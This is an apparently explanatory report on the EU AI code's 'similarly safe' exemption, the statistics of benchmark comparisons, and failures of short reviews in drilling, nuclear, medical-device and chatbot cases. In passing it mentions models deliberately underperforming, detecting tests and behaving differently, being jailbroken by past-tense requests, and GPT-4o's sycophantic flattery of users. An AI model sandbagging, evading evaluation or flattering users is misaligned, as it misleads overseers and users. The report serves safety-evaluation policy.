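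The benchmarks in an Appendix 2 comparison must meet the code's standards for rigorous testing and elicitation, but a lighter-touch evaluation does not have to. Suppose a company runs an automated chemistry quiz every month during training. It can use a low score as a reason to continue until the next check, but it can include that score in a similarly-safe finding only if the quiz met those standards.

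### When the finding stops holding

A reference model can lose its status, for example when researchers find a dangerous ability that its original testers missed. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference model or to complete everything it skipped for the new model. Appendix 2 does not make clear whether the six months start when the problem arises or when the developer learns of it. It also does not require the developer to check the replacement model for the same flaw.

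Six months would be a long time to leave a dangerous model without further checks, but other parts of the code apply sooner. A developer must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The code gives these examples:

- one of the conditions that the developer named in advance as invalidating its case has come about;
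- the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, or will do so;
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

The definition of a similar model includes safe reference models, so a serious incident involving the reference can require a new report on every model cleared by comparison with it. Each new report requires another full assessment. The developer must finish within "a reasonable amount of time", and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The six months are best understood as time to arrange outside testing and complete the other skipped duties, not as permission to delay acting on a known danger.

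The deadline is stricter when a developer's own deliberate change to a model triggers the update, because the developer must complete the assessment and the report before releasing that change. Developers must also update every six months for their most capable models. A developer can skip a six-monthly update under the similarly-safe exemption, if the model has not changed since the last report, or if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month.

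### Three releases under the rule

Suppose a company distils a smaller model from a flagship that it has fully assessed, and offers it online behind the same filters. The company knows both models well, and the smaller one scores lower on every biology benchmark, so the finding for biological weapons looks sound. A finding for cyberattacks is harder to justify, because the code lists scalability as a possible source of risk, and an attacker might be able to afford a thousand copies of the smaller model but not of the flagship. Distillation can also change how a model behaves, which capability scores would not reveal, so the company needs separate evidence about loss of control. If it plans to publish the smaller model's weights, users could remove the safeguards, and the comparison with a filtered flagship would probably no longer hold.

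Now suppose the company leaves the flagship unchanged but gives it control of users' email and files. The glossary treats versions with different tools as separate models in comparisons, so the company could try to compare the new version with the old one. But the tools are a known difference, and the company must test the model with them. It might reasonably use the comparison to clear the new version on biological weapons risk, but email access creates new ways to deceive people and spread malicious software. The code also lists additional tools as an example of a material change. The rule therefore covers a release that a trigger based only on test scores would miss.

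A company usually cannot rely on a comparison with a competitor's model because it lacks the required information about that model. The code assumes that a company can see enough of its own models, and of any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A competitor's model that is available only online does not meet this condition. A model with public weights comes closer, although its developer may have kept the training data and the details of its safeguards private. The AI Office must also have received a report on the competitor's model, unless the model was on the market before the chapter was published. This requirement would be a further obstacle to comparisons with newer models from Meta, which has not committed to submitting such reports.

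Developers sometimes argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors already offer similar models. Appendix 2 does not support this "marginal risk" argument, because a safe reference model must itself pose an acceptable risk. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

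### Whether a cleared model can become a reference

Suppose a company clears model B by comparing it with model A, which had a full assessment and outside testing. The company then wants to clear model C by comparing it with B. Appendix 2 does not expressly forbid this. The AI Office has a report on B, and the company could argue that B completed the full process because the code excused it from the outside tests.

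The opposite reading, that a model cleared by comparison cannot itself serve as a reference model, is stronger. When a reference model loses its status, the company must complete the "previously exempted" parts of the full process for the model it had cleared, which implies that the cleared model had not completed the whole process. Under the code, readers must also interpret its provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A chain of comparisons would let a company release models that differed more and more from the last one outsiders had tested, since each step could include a minor gain that the company was entitled to disregard. Regulators of medical devices have long allowed such chains, and a later section describes the results.

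The problem is worse if A was on the market before July 2025, because the chain could then begin with a model that never had the code's full assessment. A cautious developer would compare C directly with A, or have outsiders test B before using it as a reference.

### Use, guidance and criticism

No developer appears to have published a finding under Appendix 2 for a named model. At least one company, OpenAI, has planned for the rule, which its Frontier Governance Framework includes among the reasons for not updating a report. The lack of public examples is weak evidence of how often developers use the rule, because they send the justification to the AI Office and the finding can remove the duty to publish a summary.

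The drafters asked the AI Office to provide continuing guidance and recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. The guidance so far has covered related subjects. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk, and the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside testers. The AI Office does not appear to have explained what counts as a "minor" gain or a "sufficiently wide" margin, or whether a cleared model can become a reference.

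Opinions of the wider code differ. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that the code would give companies a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. During drafting, some in the industry wanted developers to assess only the model itself, not the products others might build with it. That would have made it much easier to clear an unchanged model with access to email. The final code kept tools and expected uses in the assessment, and the comparison rule would be far weaker without them.

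Safety researchers object more to the discretion that the code leaves to developers. GovAI finds that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. These differences make comparisons with a competitor's model even less reliable. GovAI also finds that evaluators pay less consistent attention to special arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which give selected users different access to a model. This inconsistency also affects comparisons within one company, because a model's public version can match the reference model while its version for trusted users poses a greater risk.

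Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Appendix 2 partly addresses this criticism by requiring a developer to tell the AI Office which model it chose as a reference and why the new one is similar, but outsiders may see none of this. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal such choices without dictating them. For a similarly-safe finding, a short public entry could name the reference model, the risks covered, the benchmarks and margin used, and any higher scores the developer disregarded. The developer already needs all of this for its report to the AI Office, so publishing it would take little extra work.

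## What quick tests can and cannot show

A few days of automated testing can justify skipping a full assessment only if the tests would probably have revealed a serious danger. Most quick tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with standard scoring. They rank models fairly well but are weak evidence of how much harm a model could do. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), which presents a benchmark for defensive security work, cautions that its scores give a "relative signal" for comparing two systems and do not predict how either would perform in a particular organisation.

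### Three kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of test that differ in cost and strength of evidence. The forum is an industry body, so its account is a good guide to what its members do, but not an independent judgment of whether they do enough.

In a relative capability assessment, evaluators compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a reference model. In a bottleneck assessment, they test for a specific ability that experts believe most attackers lack. For example, if poor laboratory skills stop novices from making a biological weapon, evaluators test whether the model can guide them through laboratory protocols. In a threat simulation assessment, evaluators rehearse much of an attack using safe substitutes, for example in an uplift trial with novices.

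| Test | Time or cost | What a pass supports | How a pass can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | days | the model is no more capable than the reference model in the areas tested | the reference model was riskier than anyone knew, or the benchmarks missed the dangerous skill |
| Bottleneck | a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold | at least one obstacle to the attack remains, even if anybody can use the model | experts chose the wrong obstacle, or attackers get the missing skill from a second model |
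| Threat simulation | "extremely resource intensive" | the model gives little help in the scenario tested | the trial had too few participants, or a slightly different attack would work |

A pass on a relative assessment is only as reliable as the reference model's clearance, including any safeguards that clearance relied on. A bottleneck assessment needs no reference model, so it is the better choice when the developer doubts the reference model's earlier assessment.

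According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip all three tests for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad measures. The forum considers this early screening sufficient evidence of lower risk. It makes an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a general reasoning score is a poor measure of a narrow skill.

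*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, proposes a more cautious arrangement. Every model would get a cheap capability screen that also checks for signs of manipulation and loss of control, for instance in simulated conversations. Models above a set capability level, and any model meant for a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis, would then get targeted safety tests.

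### How many risky releases a screen clears

The effect of a screen's errors depends on how common risky releases are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer makes 40 releases and two of them (5%) carry significant new risk. Its screen catches 80% of the risky releases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The fractions below are averages over many such sets of 40.

| | Sent to full assessment | Cleared | Total |
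|---|---|---|---|
| Significant new risk | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| No significant new risk | 3.8 | 34.2 | 38 |
| Total | 5.4 | 34.6 | 40 |

The developer carries out 5.4 full assessments instead of 40 and misses 0.4 risky releases. About 1.2% of the releases it clears are risky (0.4 out of 34.6), compared with 5% before screening.

The 80% catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to establish. A developer can estimate it only by fully assessing some of the releases its screen cleared, preferably a random sample. Even if the developer fully assessed 35 cleared releases and found nothing wrong, as many as 8% of all cleared releases could still be risky, at 95% confidence.

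Adding a second quick test would cut the missed releases from 0.4 to 0.08 if it also caught 80% of dangerous models and its errors were independent of the first test's. Errors are rarely independent, because two automated tests with the same poor prompting tend to miss the same dangerous model.

### When skipping the full assessment is worthwhile

The decision rule compares the harm that a full assessment would prevent, on average, with its cost. A developer should skip the assessment only if

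p × a × L < C

where p is the chance that the release carries significant new risk, a is the chance that the full assessment would avert the resulting harm, L is the loss if nobody averts it, and C is the cost of the assessment, including delay.

Suppose p is the 1.2% from the example, a is 50% and C is $5 million. The two sides are equal when L is about $865 million (using the unrounded 1.156%). The developer therefore only needs to judge whether the loss is above or below that figure. Without the screen, p would be 5% and the break-even loss would be $200 million.

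L is an average over all risky releases, including those that nobody misuses. If one risky release in a hundred leads to a $10 billion disaster and the others do no harm, L is $100 million and the rule favours skipping the full assessment. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, L is $10 billion and the rule clearly favours doing it. People who agree about a model's test scores can therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the worst case.

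The break-even loss also depends on how many risky releases the screen catches. If it catches only half, about 2.8% of the releases it clears are risky, and the break-even loss falls to about $352 million.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment. In the same invented example, a stricter screen that caught 95% of risky releases and wrongly flagged 30% of the others would send 13.3 releases to full assessment. The 7.9 extra assessments would cost $39.5 million and catch another 0.3 risky releases. At a 50% chance of averting each harm, the stricter screen would be worth its cost if L exceeded about $263 million.

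The rule gives the right answer for society only if L includes everyone's losses. Bengio and colleagues observe that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent them. A developer that counts only its own losses but pays the full cost of the assessment will skip it too often.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose the reference model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and the new model answers 62 out of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but 100 questions per model is too small a sample for a developer to conclude that the models are equally capable.

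The standard error of the difference measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample of questions to another:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of questions each model answers. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula to decide when leading models are too close to tell apart. In the example, the standard error is 6.9 points. The upper 95% limit on the difference is 2 + 1.645 × 6.9, or about 13 points, so the new model could be about 13 points better than the reference model and still produce this result.

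An ordinary significance test assumes that the models are equal and checks for evidence against that assumption. A small or noisy test rarely finds such evidence, so a developer that tests carelessly is more likely to find no difference, which is the result it wants.

A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. For dangerous capabilities, a higher score is worse, so the evaluator assumes that the new model's score exceeds the reference model's by at least the margin. The model passes only if the data rule this out, with the upper confidence limit on the difference below the margin. With a 5-point margin, the model in the example fails because its upper limit is 13.

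The number of questions each model must answer is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / m²

where m is the margin and z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the evaluator accepts. Suppose both models would score about 60% over the long run. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that is exactly 5 points better (z₁ = 1.645) and wants an 80% chance of passing an identical one (z₂ = 0.842). Then n = 2.487² × 0.48 / 0.05², or about 1,190 questions for each model.

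This figure assumes that the models answer separate samples of questions. Evaluators can usually give both models the same questions, which removes some of the noise. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, about 495 shared questions are enough.

A clearly weaker model needs a much smaller test. If the new model's true score is 50% and the reference model's is 60%, separate samples of about 135 questions give the same error rates. Short findings therefore require the most testing when the two models are nearly equal, which is also when developers are most tempted to rely on a few similar scores.

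Many of the best tests are too small for close comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a suite of 71 hacking challenges. With separate samples of 71 challenges and scores near 60%, the smallest margin an evaluator could use at these error rates is about 20 points. Running each challenge several times reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't show how the model would do on challenges outside the suite.

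Statistics cannot determine the right margin, because that depends on how much extra capability would matter. The Frontier Model Forum considers modest gains acceptable when a model is far from a danger threshold, since even a large measurement error would not bring it close. Near the threshold, a small gain could matter a lot. Evaluators should also write down the margin before they see the scores. The forum says this practice, called preregistration, protects against changing the criteria afterwards, but warns that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. They can record any changes they make as a result, and the reasons for them.

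### Comparing several benchmarks

More benchmarks make evaluators less likely to overlook a dangerous skill, but they also make a high score by chance more likely. Suppose a new model is identical to its reference, so that on any one benchmark it has an even chance of scoring higher, ignoring ties. If a rule required it to score no higher on any of five independent benchmarks, with no margin of error, it would pass only about once in 32 times, or (½)⁵. The EU code's condition on benchmark scores avoids this problem by allowing a negligible margin of error.

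Suppose a rule passes any model that does not score significantly higher than a comparison model on any of five benchmarks, with each model answering 100 questions per benchmark. A model whose true score is 5 points higher on all five would still pass more than a third of the time.

Non-inferiority tests prevent this but need more data. If an identical model has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising the overall chance to 80% requires about 2,160 questions per benchmark for each model. These figures assume that the results are independent, but scores on real benchmarks in the same field tend to rise and fall together, so the problem is usually smaller.

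### Small increases that add up

Each release can correctly pass a comparison with the previous one even as the models become much more capable over several releases. Suppose a release passes if it scores no more than 5 points above the one before it. Ten releases that each score 2 points higher than the last would all pass, but the tenth would score 20 points above the original model.

Comparing every release with the original model prevents this drift. The third release would be 6 points above the original and would need a full assessment. If the assessment cleared it, it could become the new reference. Anthropic's earlier policy worked this way.

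To use an old model as a fixed reference, the developer has to keep it running and retest it with current methods, because scores from weaker testing years ago would make harmless successors look like large advances. The benchmark must also have room for higher scores.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning the leading models' scores were too close to distinguish reliably. They classed a benchmark this way when the best and fifth-best models were less than about 0.6 standard errors apart. The count depends heavily on their method. When they changed how the calculation accounted for benchmark size, about four in five benchmarks changed category, although the ranking from least to most saturated stayed similar.

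Larger benchmarks were less saturated, and those written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this result is weak.

Specialist safety tests also become too easy to show the limits of what models can do. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking challenges, which take a skilled person up to 12 hours, even with a tight limit on computing. AISI could not tell from the suite how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer tasks.

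A saturated benchmark is dangerous in a short finding because models with different capabilities score about the same on it. Evaluators can check for saturation by also testing a third model known to be more capable than the reference model. If those two score about the same, the benchmark could not have shown that the new model was more capable either.

Scores can also cluster well below 100% because the benchmark is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had checks that rejected working solutions. A low score on such a test may reflect faulty checks more than the model's ability.

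### How computing time changes a score

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and evaluators usually limit how many a model may use on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI raised those limits for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also let the models summarise earlier work when short of space and submit more than one answer.

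| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

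The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath average is imprecise because the sample had only 12 problems. The small gains in programming are also easy to misread. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks, but measures it from 1 million tokens, well below the upper end of the usual range. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens to save money would miss most of that gain.

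Tight limits can also distort comparisons between models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. Two models can therefore tie on a small budget even though the newer one would do better on a larger one. The researchers recommend comparing models across the same wide range of budgets. Evaluators should also include budgets that a well-funded attacker could afford, because two models can perform equally at every budget tested and both become dangerous at a larger one.

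The effect is large in cybersecurity. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. It also estimated that frontier models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take humans about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. The 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the newest models' near-perfect results on the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI's earlier work with the evaluation firm Irregular, also concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models' cyber capabilities.

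In McFadyen and colleagues' study, repeated attempts raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not. The researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, which overstates how much the model helps someone who cannot recognise a correct answer. An attacker who can run an exploit gets feedback on whether it works, so single-attempt tests are especially likely to understate the risk of cyberattacks.

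Computing costs are a poor reason to keep the limits low. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, running 1,190 tasks at 10 million tokens each would cost about $60,000 per model, far less than a $5 million full assessment. It is much harder to write 1,190 sound tasks that each require hours of expert work.

### Tools, refusals and results that go out of date

A model's score also depends on the tools it has during the test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that can't overcome a bottleneck with today's tools may be able to with tools released later. Methods for drawing out capabilities often improve quickly after a model's release, as many more people start working with it. The forum therefore suggests leaving a safety margin for such improvements or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

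Refusals can hide what a model knows, so evaluators should test a version trained to refuse less. They should also investigate an unexpectedly low score, which could result from a faulty test set-up or a model deliberately underperforming.

A model may gain new abilities or tools without any change in its scores on older benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that experts decide whether a new ability changes the threat, even when the model ranks below the frontier on general benchmarks. Longer memory for text might make little difference to the threat, while the ability to troubleshoot an experiment from photographs could remove an obstacle that had stopped novices.

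### What matching scores can hide

Two models can get similar benchmark scores but behave very differently. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. A developer that compared only those scores would have cleared the warmer version as equivalent to the original.

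Average scores also hide uneven progress. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even as their overall scores rise. A smaller model can also beat a larger one on some tasks, as Claude Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 on part of the RNA test. Evaluators should read the results task by task and ask an expert about any dangerous task that only the new model solves.

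The targeted tests Vanschoren proposes could reveal some of these differences, but fixed tests go out of date as models advance. He suggests reviewing them every six months.

### Weaknesses that full assessments share

A full assessment adds experts, time and more realistic tests, but it does not remove all these problems. Trials with human participants are often small. Suppose 25 novices attempt a task with a model's help and 25 without it, and the model raises the true success rate from 20% to 40%. The standard error of the difference is about 13 points, so the trial would detect this large effect less than half the time. Such trials can also overstate the danger, because the organisers supply equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

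Outside evaluators often have too little time and access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who can only send prompts and read the answers may miss capabilities they could find by examining the model's internal workings or training it further. The paper suggests that prompt-only access may be enough for a minor update, and recommends deeper access for large jumps in capability. This approach is sensible if someone has already established that the update is minor.

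No set of tests covers every use of a general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues mention research in which people bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models that detect a test and behave differently during it can produce misleading results in both quick screens and full assessments.

These weaknesses reduce a, the chance that a full assessment would avert the harm, which weakens the case for doing one. Poor elicitation and unrealistic tasks also make the quick screen less reliable, which raises p and strengthens the case. If a falls from 50% to 25% in the earlier example and the screen catches 50% of risky releases instead of 80%, the break-even loss drops from $865 million to about $704 million. With those numbers, the developer has slightly more reason to do the full assessment than before, even though it is half as likely to avert the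 harm.

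## Cases in which a short finding missed the harm

Four short findings, on an oil well, a nuclear plant, a hip implant and a chatbot, went wrong badly enough that investigators, doctors or the company itself worked out why. None of the four cases clearly shows that a full review would have caught the problem.

### The Macondo oil well

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded above BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. The well leaked oil for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's exploration plan a year earlier under a categorical exclusion, so nobody wrote an environmental assessment for the well itself.

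The exclusions MMS used dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) reproduces their wording. The main one covered exploration plans in the central and western Gulf and had not changed as the wells it covered became deeper and more complex. Its exceptions included facilities in "relatively untested deepwater" and those using "new or unusual technology". Macondo lay under almost 5,000 feet of water and arguably fell under these exceptions. But the wording specified no depth, and companies had drilled more than 3,700 wells in over 1,000 feet of water by 2010, so officials could treat deep water as tested.

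Officials at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) reviewed BP's plan twice in the spring of 2009. They checked its effects on marine sanctuaries, shipwrecks and seabed features, but did not analyse a blowout or an oil spill, because earlier reviews had covered both. BP's plan estimated that the worst spill could release 162,000 barrels a day. A separate MMS office compared that figure with BP's clean-up plan, but it does not appear in the agency's environmental documents. The law gave MMS only 30 days to decide.

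However, four reviews covered the Macondo well, including two full environmental impact statements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*. The report concludes that MMS appears to have followed its own procedure. The full statements dealt with the leasing programme, and they were also wrong about large spills. They discussed spills in ranges starting at 1,000 and 10,000 barrels, and concluded that oil from deep water would mostly break down before it reached the shore. One of them described the 1979 blowout of Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. MMS left Ixtoc out of its estimate of how likely spills were because it had happened outside US waters. Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010) calls the agency's spill analysis cursory and over-optimistic.

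MMS's own figures show how a risk can look negligible for one well and still matter for a whole programme. The agency counted about 7 blowouts for every 1,000 wells started, and 21% of blowouts spilled oil or drilling fluid, which is about one spill in 680 wells. At that rate, the deepwater wells drilled by 2010 would have produced five or six spills of any size. An official who reviewed one well at a time could call a spill unlikely every time and nearly always be right. The agency called spills of 1,000 barrels or more "low-probability events", but in the same document it put the chance of at least one from the Central Gulf leases as a group at 69–86% over 40 years.

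An MMS assessment from May 2000 came closest to a warning. It estimated that stopping a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days and recommended more research into the consequences. The agency decided that none of the research was urgent enough to delay drilling. The assessment also proposed evaluating measures to prevent and contain spills, but these measures do not appear in the later statements, lease conditions or exclusion reviews.

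If MMS had written a full statement for Macondo like the earlier ones, it would probably have repeated their assumption that no catastrophic spill was foreseeable. A statement that used BP's worst case and the Ixtoc record could have shown how poorly prepared everyone was to contain a deep leak. It would not have prevented the explosion, because environmental reviewers do not test a well's cement or valves. The exclusion's main fault was that it relied on an earlier full assessment that was mistaken.

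From June 2010 the agency again required companies to describe blowouts and worst-case spills in their plans, a requirement that a 2008 notice had limited. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI curbs use of CXs offshore in wake of CEQ report*, the Department of the Interior then restricted use of the exclusions offshore. The agency expected to write an environmental assessment for each deepwater exploration plan for the foreseeable future.

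### The San Onofre steam generators

A steam generator at a nuclear plant contains thousands of thin tubes that transfer heat from the reactor's water to make steam for the turbines. The tubes also help keep radioactive material inside the plant. Southern California Edison replaced the generators in both working reactors at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011, a project it expected to cost about $680 million.

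Edison used a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, that lets an operator change a plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend its licence, unless the change meets any of eight criteria. These include more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, the possibility of a new type of accident, and a departure from the calculation methods described in the plant's safety report. The operator's staff screen a change first and write an evaluation if the screening identifies something that might matter.

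The new generators had the same height and diameter as the old ones, but 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and a different design of anti-vibration bars. After its screening, Edison sent only three issues to a written evaluation, all about methods of calculation. The company marked the first seven criteria as not applicable, decided that the new methods did not meet the eighth, and concluded that it did not need an amendment.

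On 31 January 2012, less than a year after Edison finished installing the generators in Unit 3, one of the tubes leaked. Inspectors found that tubes had worn by rubbing against each other, and eight tubes failed pressure tests. Unit 2's generators also had unexpected wear. The NRC blamed vibration caused by the design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The leak was small and the operators shut the reactor down safely, so the harm was mainly financial. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison closed both permanently in 2013.

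The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) identified at least 14 changes in calculation methods that Edison did not mention in its screening. Two NRC managers who reviewed the document afterwards also objected to unsupported general claims, such as a "vast improvement" in the materials' resistance to wear. One said he would have told Edison its documentation was inadequate.

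NRC inspectors had looked at the same documents in 2009 and reported no problem. The inspector assigned to the generators had joined the NRC straight from college and was on about his second such inspection. He recalled spending two or three days on them. US operators complete about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year, so a plant with two reactors produces about 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations in the three years between inspections. The team at San Onofre examined 15 screenings and 8 evaluations. An operator's decision that a change needs no written evaluation therefore gets much less scrutiny than the evaluations themselves.

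The baseline was also incomplete, because the plant's safety report did not describe how engineers had modelled the flow of water and steam in the original generators. A senior NRC inspector concluded that Edison could not have departed from a method that the report did not contain. A change in the calculation that mattered most for vibration therefore did not count under the rule. An AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing a new model with an old system card that never covered the relevant behaviour.

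NRC managers disagreed about whether a licence review would have caught the flaw. The former head of the regional office called the generators "basically unlicensable". He said reviewers would have questioned the design's 95% limit on the void fraction (the share of steam in the mixture flowing past the tubes), because no other plant exceeded 90%. The former director of reactor regulation replied that the short process was never meant to find design flaws and that buying good equipment is the operator's job. The leader of the leak investigation team said his office had concluded that the flow speeds it later relied on were not available when Edison made its finding.

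All three were speaking after the failure, but reviewers would not have needed hindsight to see that a void fraction of 95% was unusual. This is good evidence that a full review could have helped. An NRC researcher who ran an independent model after the leak also found inconsistencies with the one used for the design. Licence reviewers would probably have asked the right question, but it is less certain that they would have answered it correctly because, as the former regional head acknowledged, a licence review does not validate a design.

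The NRC never documented whether Edison had needed an amendment. Its inspectors closed one question because the agency had approved the same software for "similar" uses, although the rule requires approval for the "intended" use. NRC (2015) lists 17 actions in response to the case, on topics such as complying with the rule and identifying design problems earlier.

### Metal-on-metal hip implants

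High-risk medical devices normally need premarket approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that need review go through a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The company has to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market.

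Some high-risk devices also used the short route, because their type was already on sale when Congress introduced the system in 1976. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to schedule their move to full approval, but the agency had not finished by December 2012, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket, were among the devices still using the short route.

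The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its predicates (the earlier devices it was compared with), their predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices. The ASR XL combined a porous surface for bone to grow into, metal-on-metal contact and unusually large heads of 57 to 63 mm. DePuy compared these features with those of different earlier devices, none of which had all three. The clearance therefore gave little evidence of how the combination would wear inside a patient.

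The long chain weakened the comparison further. As Ardaugh and colleagues explain, many predicates were never assessed for safety and effectiveness, so equivalence means only that a new device seems no worse than an old one. A company can even use a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. Small increases in risk could add up along a chain, and a designer could also combine features from several chains for the first time.

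Clearance files could contain very little information. The FDA's published summary (2004) for another company's hip system, Biomet's M2a/C2a, has "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing.

DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Data from British hospitals indicated that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) describes how the FDA ordered all makers of metal-on-metal hips in May 2011 to study their products in patients. Full approval might have produced this evidence before sales began.

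Under full approval, the FDA would have judged the whole implant on its own evidence, which is a large advantage over comparing its features separately. But Redberg told UCSF (2013) that even this route does not always involve randomised trials. A short trial could also have missed the problem. In one small group of patients with ASR hips, no implant failed in the first year, but surgeons had replaced about a third within five years, so a one-year trial in that group would have missed the failures. Full approval would probably have prevented much of the harm only if the FDA had insisted on following patients for several years. Since 2016 the agency has required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

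### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

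OpenAI treated the update as a routine improvement, expected it to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It published no formal finding that the update was exempt from full assessment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks such an update received. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests focused mainly on malicious users. They also tested the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff chatted with the model, and a small number of users tried it so that OpenAI could compare it with the existing version. OpenAI tested for severe risks, such as biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier.

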